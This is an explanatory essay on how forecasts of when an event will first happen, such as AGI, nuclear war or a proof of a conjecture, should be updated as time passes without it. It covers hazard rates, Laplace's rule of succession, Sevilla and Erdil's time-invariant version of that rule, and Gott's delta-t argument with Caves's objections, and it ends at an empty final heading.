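# How a forecast of when something will first happen should change as time passes without it

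## What a year without the event does to a forecast

An arrival-time forecast gives the probability that an event will first happen by each of a range of dates. People make such forecasts about fusion power, proofs of famous conjectures, nuclear war and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Each year without the event is evidence that should change the forecast, and how much depends on what the forecaster believed at the start. Two people who gave the event the same probability of happening by 2030 can rightly disagree about the probability for 2040 if 2030 passes without it.

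The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until a patient dies or a machine breaks down. Engineers call it reliability theory, and economists call it duration analysis. Researchers in those fields usually have data on many patients or machines. Someone forecasting AGI has only one case, which is still unresolved, so her forecast depends much more on her starting beliefs.

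The arrival time, T, is the date on which the event first happens, which may be never. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) describes the two functions that matter most. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. "Survival" refers to the wait continuing, which can be confusing when people hope for the event.

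The hazard for a year is the probability that the event happens that year given that it hasn't happened before, which is easy to confuse with today's probability that it happens that year. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 80 of them the event hasn't happened by the start of 2035, and in 8 of those it happens during 2035. Today's probability for 2035 is 8 out of 100, or 8%, while the hazard is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If the hazards for the next three years are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the probability that the event still hasn't happened after three years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃).

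The prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the set she holds afterwards. Here the evidence is non-arrival, the observation that the event has not happened by a given date.

### Striking out the dates that have passed

At the end of 2026, a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030, a 20% chance of happening from 2031 to 2040, and a 50% chance of happening later or never. If the event has not happened by the end of 2030, she removes the 30%. The remaining probabilities add up to 70%, so she divides each by 0.7 to make them add up to 100%. The chance for 2031 to 2040 becomes 20/70, about 29%, and the chance for "later or never" becomes 50/70, about 71%. In symbols, the chance that the event happens by the end of 2040, given that it has not happened by the end of 2030, is 1 − S(2040)/S(2030),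 here 1 − 0.5/0.7, where S(t) is the original probability that the event has not happened by the end of year t.

This is the simplest form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the observed outcome was if that hypothesis is true. Reaching 2030 without the event is impossible if T is in 2028, so the probability of that hypothesis drops to zero. It is certain if T is in 2035, in 2090 or never, so the probabilities of those hypotheses all grow by the same factor to bring the total back to 1. This rescaling accounts only for the passage of time. If the forecaster has also learned, say, that the research has stalled or sped up, she needs a further update on that news.

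Her probability that the event happens by 2040 has fallen from 50% to 29%, but her probability that it happens between 2031 and 2040 has risen from 20% to 29%. Her even-odds date was the end of 2040 and is now later. If she had originally put more than 35% on "never", though, she no longer has an even-odds date, because she now gives "never" a probability of more than half.

The same three numbers also imply, though she may not have noticed, that if 2030 passed without the event, she would think it much less likely in any given year than before. A 30% chance over four years is a hazard of about 8.5% a year, while a 29% chance over the ten years after a miss is only about 3.3% a year. She may have good reasons for the drop, such as a burst of investment that will either produce results soon or end. If she has none, she should reconsider the forecast. Asking "if not by 2030, when?" is therefore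 a useful way to check whether someone's probabilities are consistent.

People are bad at this calculation when they do it by intuition. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave students a problem about a late bus. It is 11:30 at night, and 60% of the city's routes still run at this hour. If this one does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots before midnight. This is equivalent to ten equally likely slots, six before midnight and four standing for "no bus tonight". After one empty slot, nine remain and five of them are before midnight, so the chance that the bus comes at all is 5/9. After three empty slots it is 3/7, and after five it is 1/5. Over the same period, the chance that the bus comes in the very next slot rises from 1/10 to 1/9, then 1/7, then 1/5. It is therefore consistent for a waiting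 passenger to think it less likely that the bus will come at all and more likely that it will come in the next five minutes.

None of the 61 students got all three numbers right on either this problem or a matching one about a letter that might be in a desk. Only 12 got both directions of change right. In about two thirds of the answers, students kept a probability fixed when it should have changed, either the chance that the thing was there at all or the chance for each slot. One student insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk remained 80%.

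Students did much better when the missing possibility was drawn for them. Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent "somewhere else". A third of a new group of 54 students then solved the problem, though none of them solved the bus problem that followed. Forecasters can do the same by drawing slots for "never". Without those slots, a forecaster assumes that the event will happen by some final date, and stays certain of it however much of that time passes without the event. Sherlock Holmes was certain in this way that one of six plaster busts hid a pearl, so finding nothing in the first five would not have made him doubt it.

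### Three shapes of waiting

Everyone rescales in the same way, so forecasters who disagree about what a miss means must have priors with different shapes, even if they gave the same odds for 2030. Suppose a second forecaster also gave a 30% chance by 2030, but gave 60% for 2031–2040 and 10% for later or never. After the same miss, her probability for 2031–2040 rises to 60/70, or about 86%.

Waiting for a bus illustrates the main ways a forecast can change as time passes without the event. Suppose first that buses run exactly every 20 minutes and a passenger arrives without knowing the timetable. The University of Rhode Island lecture note *Regular Versus Random Schedules* gives the average wait as half the interval, which is 10 minutes here. If she has already waited 10 minutes, the bus must come within the next 10, so her expected remaining wait has fallen to 5 minutes.

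Now suppose that bad weather has scattered the buses, so that they arrive at random, still every 20 minutes on average. The average wait is now 20 minutes, because a passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. After 10 minutes with no bus, her expected remaining wait is still 20 minutes. A random process with a known, constant rate k has the survival function S(t) = e^(−kt). Such a process is memoryless, and as Ord notes, the time still to go does not depend on the time already spent.

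The last passenger knows that the buses come at random but does not know how often. *The Bus Stop Problems* (2013) treats this problem for any prior over the rate, but two possible rates are enough to show the effect. Suppose she thinks the buses are equally likely to come every 10 minutes or every 60 minutes on average. When she arrives, she expects to wait 35 minutes. Ten minutes without a bus is much more likely if they come every 60 minutes than if they come every 10, so after waiting that long she gives the 10-minute average only about a 30% chance and expects to wait another 45 minutes.

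| What the passenger knows | Expected further wait on arrival | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes | Hazard per minute, from arrival to 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 20-minute timetable, phase unknown | 10 min | 5 min | 2.5 min | rises from 5% to 20% |
| Random buses, 20 minutes apart on average | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | stays at 5% |
| Random buses, 10 or 60 minutes apart on average | 35 min | 45 min | 49 min | falls from 5.8% to 3.5% |

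All three shapes occur in everyday life, and people seem to be able to tell them apart. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial information, such as how long a man of a given age would live or how much a film would earn given its takings so far. They compared the answers with the best predictions that real data allow. Lifespans cluster around 75 years in a bell curve, so the best guess stays near 75 until the man gets close to that age, and is then only a few years more than his current age. Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn a great deal, so the best guess is about one and a half times the takings so far. A film that has taken $6 million should be expected to reach $9 million, and one that has taken $40 million should be expected to reach $60 million.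 The best guess for a member's total time in the US House of Representatives adds the same number of years however long the member has already served.

The students' answers were indistinguishable from the best predictions in all three cases. Applying a rule to the wrong quantity gives absurd predictions. For example, the film rule would have a 10-year-old girl die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. The formulas may not carry over directly to forecasts, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life or the film's run, which shifts the prediction further towards short totals. Someone who has followed a research field from its beginning has no reason to make that shift, and should only rule out the dates that have passed and rescale the remaining probabilities.

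The 2011 forum post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* assumes that the chance of an AI takeoff within the next ten years will keep rising as technology improves, and asks whether further years without one should at some point start to lower the estimate. The three shapes show that there is no general date for such a point. For anyone who thinks a takeoff might never happen, the chance that it ever does falls from the first year without one. The chance for the next ten years rises and falls with the hazard. If a forecaster expects AI to arrive within a definite window, this ten-year chance climbs as the window shortens and drops sharply when it closes. It falls from the start if the forecaster thinks the yearly chance is constant but has little idea how large it is.

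### A constant chance and a constant belief

People most often confuse a fixed physical chance with a fixed degree of belief when the subject is nuclear war. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a September 2026 lecture (Bunn, 2026), points out that even a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up over the long term. Over a century, it comes to about 10%. That arithmetic is right if the chance really is 1 in 1,000 every year. But nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war, so a figure like this is someone's average over many possibilities, and it should change as years pass without a war.

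Nagasaki marked the 81st anniversary of its bombing in August 2026 (Yamaguchi, 2026), and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since that attack. Imagine an observer in 1945 who thought the yearly chance of another nuclear war was equally likely to be 3% or 0.3%. Her estimate for the first year was therefore 1.65%. The probability of 81 years without nuclear war is about 8% if the yearly chance is 3%, and about 78% if it is 0.3%. By 2026 she should therefore put slightly under 10% probability on the 3% chance, and her estimate for the coming year should be about 0.56%, about a third of what it was. Her estimate should fall even if the world has become no safer because, as Ord points out, the change is in the observer.

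The same mistake also inflates estimates of future risk. If the observer treats 0.56% as a fixed yearly chance and compounds it over the next hundred years, she gets a 43% chance of war. If she compounds the rate for each of her two possible worlds separately, she gets 33%. Most of the difference comes from the dangerous world, where the first war can happen only once, however high the yearly rate.

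Decades without nuclear war are not enough on their own to establish how high the risk is. Her estimate could never have dropped below 0.3%, because she allowed for nothing lower, and the real rate has surely changed over time. Some of the years without war were also dangerous. Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 carried a one in three chance of nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, the crisis carried as much risk as about 400 years at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. Anyone who counts 1962 as just another year without war ignores most of the evidence from that year.

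Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ask whether the world has been lucky since 1945 or whether the probability was always low. One of the old forecasts they collect shows how little a single decade without an attack can do to settle this. In 2005, a survey of 79 security experts produced a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none came. A sceptic might have said 2%. The experts had given a decade without an attack an 80% chance and the sceptic would have given it 98%, so a reader who had trusted both forecasts equally should now put about 45% on the experts' forecast and 55% on the sceptic's. In Williams and colleagues' own survey, the median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among experts and 1% among highly accurate forecasters. The drop from 20% should not be read as learning from the quiet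 years, because the newer question required at least 10 million deaths and went to different people.

Before rescaling a real forecast, a forecaster has to settle three things. They need to choose a prior, even when there is only a single case and no table of past lifespans. They need to decide what counts as elapsed opportunity, since a year in which thousands of people worked on a problem surely offered a better chance of solving it than a year in which nobody did. They also need to decide whether the event has already happened, and for something as loosely defined as AGI, people can disagree about that even when they have the same facts.

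## Laplace's rule of succession and the choice of time unit

The best-known rule for choosing a prior from a single run of experience comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1774 he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies to any series of trials, each of which is one opportunity for the event to happen. If the event has happened in s of n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If it has never happened, the chance is 1/(n + 2), so after ten trials without the event, the chance is 1 in 12.

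### Deriving the rule

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that the forecaster knows nothing about p. Laplace expressed this ignorance with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the chance is p, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and n − s failures is p^s(1 − p)^(n−s). Bayes' rule weights each value of p by that probability, and the forecaster's chance of success in the next trial is the average of p under the new weights:

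∫ p · p^s(1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s(1 − p)^(n−s) dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

*Laplace's Rule of Succession* (Yudkowsky, 2016) derives the rule with integrals and also proves it by counting, using a problem posed by Thomas Bayes. Someone rolls a ball along a billiard table, marks where it stops, and then rolls five more. If two stop to the left of the mark and three to the right, the six balls form a row with seven gaps, counting the two ends. The next ball is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. Three gaps are to the left of the marked ball, so the chance that the next ball stops on the left is 3/7, which is (2 + 1)/(5 + 2).

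The same picture gives the chance of a long run of failures. Call it a success when a ball stops to the left of the marked one. If n balls have produced no success, the marked ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls, and the chance of that was 1/(n + 1). For the next t balls to fail as well, it must be the leftmost of n + t + 1, which had a chance of 1/(n + t + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next t trials all fail, given that the first n did:

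(n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

After ten failures, the chance of ten more is therefore 11/21, or about 52%.

### What the uniform prior assumes

The rule gives the same answer as adding one success and one failure to the record, which forecasters call the virtual success and the virtual failure, and then taking the plain frequency. Without them, the estimate for anything unprecedented would be 0 out of n, and forecasters shouldn't be certain that something will never happen just because it hasn't happened yet.

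The virtual success is also a substantive assumption. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argued that the uniform prior describes someone who already knows that both success and failure are physically possible. He contrasted this with a chemist who sees one small sample from a jar of an unknown compound dissolve in water. The chemist concludes that the rest will dissolve too, whereas Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance. Someone forecasting a new technology may be closer to the chemist's position, because she may not know whether the technology is possible.

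Laplace's rule implies that the event is certain to happen eventually, however many trials have failed. After n failures, the probability that the next t trials also fail is (n + 1)/(n + t + 1), which falls towards zero as t grows. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts the statistician's suggestion of setting aside part of the prior for the two extreme cases, p = 0 and p = 1, where p is the chance of the event on each trial. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses a version proposed by the biologist Haldane, in which an unbroken run has a positive chance of continuing for ever. For example, a forecaster who puts 10% on "impossible" and spreads the other 90% uniformly over p will, after ten failures, put 55% on "impossible".

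Laplace did not think the rule suited someone who knew how the sun works. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 sunrises and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1, but added that the number would be incomparably greater for anyone who understood what regulates days and seasons (quoted in Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*).

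Statisticians disagree about which prior expresses ignorance, even for someone who knows nothing but the count. Martin and colleagues compare Laplace's uniform prior with Jeffreys's prior, another common choice, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. They note that the numerical differences are small. After ten trials, the chance that a run continues is 92% under Laplace's prior and 95% under Jeffreys's. But a forecaster waiting for a first success cares about the chance that the run ends, which is 8.3% under Laplace's prior and only 4.5% under Jeffreys's.

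### When a trial is a stretch of time

Laplace's rule depends on the number of trials, which is unclear when the evidence is a stretch of time. Ten years without an earthquake could count as one trial, ten, or 3,652 (one per day). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary seismologists who have watched a region for a decade and seen no earthquake. They apply the same rule to the same data but get different chances of another quiet decade. Ada treats the past decade as one failed trial and gets 2/3, while Byron treats it as ten failed trials and gets 11/21.

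They disagree because they started with different priors. A uniform prior gives the first trial an even chance of success, whatever its length. Ada therefore started with a 50% chance of an earthquake within ten years, and Byron with a 50% chance within one year. Byron's prior implied only a 1 in 11 chance of a decade without an earthquake, and a smaller time unit would have made that chance even lower.

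| Length of one trial | Chance of a quiet decade, before any data | Chance of a second quiet decade, after one |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Year | 1/11 (9%) | 11/21 (52%) |
| Month | 1/121 (0.8%) | 121/241 (50.2%) |
| Day | 1/3,653 (0.03%) | 3,653/7,305 (50.0%) |

The "+1" in (n + 1)/(n + t + 1) explains the pattern in the last column. It acts as an extra quiet trial, one time unit long, at the start of the record. Ada in effect adds ten quiet years to the ten she observed and gets 20/30, while Byron adds one year and gets 11/21. As the unit shrinks, the extra time approaches zero and the answer approaches 1/2.

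The choice of unit therefore matters most when the record is only a few units long. It makes little difference for a mathematical conjecture that has been open for 20 years, where the chance of a proof in the next year is 4.5% if a trial is a year and 4.7% if it is a month.

A more common mistake in practice is to compound an estimate as if it were a fixed chance, as in the nuclear war example earlier. The RAND Forecasting Initiative gives forecasters a spreadsheet formula that treats each day as a trial, estimates the daily chance with Laplace's rule, and raises the chance of a day without the event to the power of the number of days left. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long a web service is likely to last, considers the same shortcut and rejects it. The error is small over short periods. After ten years without an earthquake, the shortcut gives a 9.5% chance of one in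 the following year, compared with 9.1% from the updated calculation. Over the following ten years, though, the shortcut gives 63%, compared with 50%.

### A version that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil fix the time-unit problem by replacing trials with continuous time. They model the earthquakes as a Poisson process, which is memoryless, as in the example of the scattered buses. The survival function, or the probability of no earthquake by time t, is e^(−kt), where k is the constant rate. The forecaster doesn't know k, so she needs a prior over it.

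Jaynes derived a prior for the rate of events from the requirement that the choice of time unit should not matter. Suppose two observers time the same process with watches that run at different speeds, so that one measures a rate of k and the other measures qk. If neither has any idea of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same prior f. Their priors then agree about the physical process only if f(k) = q · f(qk) for every q, which makes f proportional to 1/k. This scale-invariant prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so a rate between one event per 100 years and one per 10 years gets the same weight as a rate between one per 1,000 years and one per 100.

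There are infinitely many such ranges in both directions, so the total weight is infinite and nobody can rescale it to 100%. Statisticians call a prior like this improper. It can still give sensible answers if the data rule out both very high and very low rates. Suppose the forecaster has seen S events in a time T. She multiplies 1/k by the probability of that record, which is proportional to k^S e^(−kT), and gets weights proportional to k^(S−1) e^(−kT). Averaging e^(−kt) over those weights gives the chance of no event during the next t:

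(1 + t/T)^(−S).

Only the ratio t/T appears, so it makes no difference whether she measures time in days or decades.

With no events, however, the weights become e^(−kT)/k. The quiet period reduces the weight on high rates but leaves infinite weight on rates close to zero. The average therefore doesn't exist, and the formula's answer of 1, which would mean that nothing will ever happen, isn't valid. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, defend these weights as a correct account of what can be learned from the quiet period. The weights can be used to compare one range of rates with another, but they give no probability that the event happens by 2030. Without some addition, the scale-invariant prior is useless for forecasting a first event.

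Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success, which raises S from 0 to 1. The chance of no event during a further time t becomes

1/(1 + t/T), or equivalently T/(T + t).

After ten quiet years, the chance of ten more quiet years is 1/2, as in the bottom row of the table. The forecaster always gives even odds that the remaining wait will be at least as long as the wait so far. The chance of an event in the next year is 1 in 11 after ten quiet years and 1 in 101 after 100. The hazard after T quiet years is 1/T, which falls as T grows, as it did for the passenger who didn't know how often the buses came.

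Sevilla and Erdil support the addition with two derivations. One applies Laplace's rule to ever shorter trials and takes the limit. The other is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. It considers only programs that print some number of zeros and then ones for ever, and gives a program with k zeros a weight proportional to 1/k². Both derivations assume that the event will happen eventually, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this assumption in the second derivation, and note that without it a program that prints zeros for ever would gain increasing weight as the wait went on.

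*Survival Times and Probabilities* derives the same formula from a flat prior on the rate. Adding a virtual success to the scale-invariant prior therefore has the same effect as using a flat prior. This shifts belief heavily towards high rates, because a flat prior gives rates between 0.1 and 1 a year ten times as much weight as rates between 0.01 and 0.1.

Any prior that is a power of k also gives forecasts that don't depend on the time unit, because changing the unit multiplies all the weights by the same constant, which cancels. Bernardo (2009), in *Comment*, points out that a prior proportional to 1/√k, which follows from a general rule of Jeffreys's, gives usable probabilities for every possible record, including an empty one. This prior amounts to half a virtual success. Under it, after a time T with no events, the chance of a further quiet time t is 1/√(1 + t/T), so ten quiet years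 give a 71% chance of ten more, compared with 50% under Sevilla and Erdil's rule.

Waiting longer doesn't show which prior is right. After 1,000 quiet years, the two priors still give a 50% and a 71% chance that the next 1,000 will also be quiet. Requiring that the forecast not depend on the time unit fixes its general form but not the number of virtual successes, which has to be chosen on some basis other than the length of the wait.

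### When to leave out the first success

If the event has already happened S times in an observed time T, the forecaster adds the virtual success to the S real ones, and the chance that the event doesn't happen during a further time t is (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)). With several successes on record, the choice of time unit hardly matters. Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* checks this with a coin that has come up heads four times in a year. By Laplace's rule, the chance of no heads next week is 90.7% with weekly tosses, 90.8% with daily tosses and 90.9% with tosses every minute. The continuous formula also gives 90.9%.

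The forecaster should leave out one of the real successes if she used it to decide where the record starts. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. The list they consulted has three, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century, and it is unclear how much earlier a historian could have detected one. If the record begins with the first known pandemic, it is bound to contain at least one. The forecaster should therefore count only the other two, because the first shows that such pandemics are possible but gives no further evidence of how often they occur.

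Their main example is a forecast, made in mid-2022, of whether Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030, about 7.5 years later. Suppose first that the forecaster knows only that the last such earthquake was in September 2015, which they round to seven years earlier. Because her record starts with that earthquake, she doesn't count it, which leaves seven years with no events. With the virtual success included, the chance of another earthquake before 2030 is 1 − 1/(1 + 7.5/7), or 51.7%.

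Now suppose she also knows about the earthquakes of April 2014 and February 2010. The record then starts with the 2010 earthquake and is 12 years long, which leaves two earthquakes to count. This time Sevilla and Erdil use the scale-invariant prior with no virtual success, because two real successes are enough for it to work. The chance of another earthquake is 1 − (12/19.5)², or about 62% (they print 62.2%).

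The rise from 51.7% to 62% understates the effect of the two extra dates, because only the first figure includes a virtual success. If the forecaster includes it both times, as Sevilla and Erdil's summary table recommends, three dates give 1 − (12/19.5)³, or about 77%. The virtual success thus raises a forecast based on three earthquakes by about 15 percentage points. With the 14 earthquakes since 1906, it raises the forecast only from 55.6% to about 58%. The choice of prior is therefore nearly irrelevant when there is a long record of successes, but someone forecasting a first arrival never has such a record.

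### Short records and long waits

Sevilla and Erdil concede that their rule gives far too high a chance of success when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed. One day after a government starts a programme to send people to another star, the rule gives a 50% chance of arrival by the next day and a 99.7% chance within a further year. They advise against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast.

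*Survival Times and Probabilities* starts with a prior on the rate k proportional to e^(−wk), which favours low rates, and then lets w shrink to zero to get the flat prior. This derivation suggests a simple correction, which is to keep w. After T years without the event, the chance of no event during a further time t is then (T + w)/(T + w + t), so w has the same effect as w extra years without the event. It is also the time within which the forecaster would have given the event even odds at the start. Laplace's rule implicitly sets w equal to one trial, so its forecast depends on whether a trial is a year or a decade.

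Suppose a forecaster would have given even odds, at the start, of success within 50 years. After one year without success, her chance for the next ten years is 16%, while the uncorrected rule gives 91%. After 100 years the figures are 6% and 9%, and after 500 they are almost the same. Sevilla and Erdil are therefore right that a mistaken time scale has little effect on their rule's forecasts once the record is long enough, but a long record doesn't correct for the wrong number of virtual successes.

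A sensible value for w has to be based on information other than the run of failures, such as how long comparable projects took. When such information exists, Sevilla and Erdil recommend the semi-informative priors that Tom Davidson developed for forecasting AGI.

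## Gott's delta-t argument and the objections to it

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that forecasts how long something will last from its present age alone. Applied to a wait, it gives the same numbers as Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule. Gott derived it without any prior over rates, assuming only that the person asking the question is asking at an unremarkable moment. His critics argue that this assumption isn't enough. If it were, forecasters would no longer have to choose a number of virtual successes.

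### A random moment in a lifetime

Gott had the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on holiday, eight years after it was built. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls reasoning that his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's beginning or end, so it came at a random moment in the Wall's life and had a 50% chance of being in the middle two quarters. If a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, it would last another 24 years, three times its age. If three quarters had passed, it would last another 2⅔ years, a third of its age. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance of the Wall lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

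To put this generally, let A be the thing's present age and D its total duration. If the moment of observation is not special, the fraction A/D is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining life is at least Y times the present age whenever A/D is no more than 1/(1 + Y), so

P(remaining life ≥ Y × A) = 1/(1 + Y).

If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a thing's life, there is an even chance that its future will be at least as long as its past, and a one in four chance that it will be at least three times as long. Gott calls this the delta-t argument and its premise the Copernican principle. For a 95% interval, he leaves out the first and last fortieths of the life. When one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and when one fortieth remains, it is 1/39 as long. The remaining life therefore has a 95% chance of being between 1/39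 and 39 times the present age. The human species is about 200,000 years old, so the argument gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

For a research problem that people have worked on for 70 years without success, the rule gives a 95% chance that the solution will come between 1.8 and 2,730 years from now. It gives a 50% chance that the problem will remain unsolved for at least another 70 years, and a 12.5% chance that it will be solved within ten.

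But the wait can end without success. Gott's rule, as stated in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007), predicts how long people will be able to observe something, so the end comes when the thing stops or when no one is left to observe it. The 12.5% is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a solution within ten years. The rule also assumes that the wait will end, since no moment can be a random point in an endless wait. For this reason, Monton and Roush (2001) objected in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott had no right to assume that humanity will not last forever. Someone working on a problem that may have no solution can make the same objection.

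### How the forecasts turned out

On the day his 1993 paper appeared, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway and asked each theatre how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within his 95% limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Gott also tested his limits on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the paper appeared. The limits were correct in 295 of the 312 cases whose outcome was known, or 94.55%.

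Two of Gott's forecasts were about when something would next happen. In 1996 James Glanz, a journalist who later described the conversation in The New York Times, asked him when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series, which they had last won in 1917. Gott gave a 95% probability that they would win more than two years later but before 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005. In October 1999, when the Dow Jones share index had gone 723 days without a record one-day fall in points, he forecast that the next would come between November 1999 and the end of 2076, unless people stopped recording the index. It came in April 2000.

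These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the interval's upper limit is always 1,521 times its lower one. Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by seeing if 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. The probabilities within the interval are more informative. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that Gott's rule gave the White Sox only a 10% chance of a title by 2005. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability would have been 26%. The title therefore favors equal chances over Gott's rule, but only slightly, by a factor of 2.6.

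Caves made the same comparison for the Chicago Cubs, who in June 2008 had not won the World Series since 1908. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title, compared with 3.5% if every team had an equal chance each year. The Cubs won in 2016. The chance of a title by then had been about 8% under Gott's rule and about 26% under the equal-chance assumption.

The Broadway shows pass a stricter test. If Gott's date fell at a random point in each run, about half the shows should have been in the first half of their runs. Sober reports that a referee checked the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002 and found 20 in the first half and 18 in the second. This supports Gott's premise that the date fell at random, but it does not show that his rule gave the right forecast for a show whose age he knew. The most important objection to the argument is about the step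 from the premise to that forecast.

### Known and unknown ages

The physicist Carlton Caves read about Gott's predictions in a magazine and set out to find the error. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) describes a prisoner who wakes in a room that will fill with poison gas when a running timer reaches exactly 30 minutes. If the timer's face is hidden, the prisoner can reasonably assume an even chance that more than 15 minutes remain. If the face shows that 20 minutes have passed, ten minutes remain, but Gott's rule would still give the prisoner a one in three chance of at least 40 more minutes.

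The same thing happens, less obviously, when lifetimes vary. Suppose two projects start every year, one lasting 10 years and the other 100. At any time, 110 projects are in progress, 10 short and 100 long.

| Present age | Projects in progress | Projects that will at least double their age | Chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | 5 | 50% |
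| 10 to 50 years | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 50 to 100 years | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All ages | 110 | 55 | 50% |

Gott's rule is right about the 110 projects taken together, and it would be right for any other mixture of lifetimes. But its 50% is an average across ages, and the chance at a particular age can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An observer who knows that a project is 60 years old should use the row for that age, which shows that the project has no chance of lasting another 60 years.

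Caves proves this in general. The claim that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives holds whatever their lifetimes are, so it contains no information about those lifetimes. Gott's interval, between 1/39 and 39 times the thing's age, also gives no number of years until the observer learns that age. Once she does, only things of that age are relevant. The chance that one of them lasts at least another Y times its age A is S((1 + Y)A)/S(A), where S is the survival function. This is the familiar rescaling by the chance of surviving to the current age. The result depends entirely on the prior over total durations, and the Copernican principle doesn't constrain that prior, because things with any distribution of lifetimes can start at random times.

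### Buch's derivation and the missing factor

Gott has also defended the rule with a Bayesian derivation that he took from a critic, P. Buch. In a 1994 letter to *Nature*, Buch started from a prior over the total duration D. If something lasts D years and the observer arrives at a random moment, every age from 0 to D is equally likely, so the probability of finding it at any particular age is proportional to 1/D. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this factor. Gott chose a scale-invariant prior, which is also proportional to 1/D, so the product is proportional to 1/D² for all durations longer than the present age. Gott's rule follows from this.

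Caves argues that this derivation leaves out half of the evidence. The chance that an observer arriving at a random moment finds a thing in progress is proportional to its total duration, D. This factor of D exactly cancels the 1/D.

The projects in the table show the cancellation. Suppose the observer comes across one that is eight years old. Short and long projects start equally often, so her prior probability that it is short is 50%. Exactly one short project and one long project of that age are in progress, so the probability is still 50% once she knows its age. She has learned only that the project lasts at least eight years. Buch's method multiplies the prior for a short project by 1/10 and the prior for a long one by 1/100, which incorrectly gives a 91% probability that the project is short.

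With the missing factor restored, Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/D². Under that prior, stretching the past and the future by the same proportion changes nothing. Caves accepts the rule for anything with no identifiable time scale, meaning no typical lifetime and no typical length for any process that could end it. He thinks such cases are rare, because human institutions have obvious time scales, such as the length of a career or a generation.

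This disagreement is equivalent to the one about whether to add a virtual success. A scale-invariant prior over the rate of events, with no virtual success, is equivalent to a prior over durations proportional to 1/D, and adding one virtual success changes it to 1/D². Buch derives the extra factor of 1/D from the observer's random arrival, while Caves objects that a random arrival can't provide it.

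Gott replied that the two factors cancel only for someone who has data on lifetimes. If nobody knows the time scale, he argued, a prior proportional to 1/D is right for things in progress, even after allowing for the greater chance of meeting long-lived ones. Caves agrees that the rule follows if the 1/D prior describes things now in progress, rather than all the things that ever exist. So they agree about the mathematics but disagree about which of these two groups the prior should describe when the time scale is unknown. The premise that the moment of observation is unremarkable doesn't settle that disagreement.

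### Six old dogs

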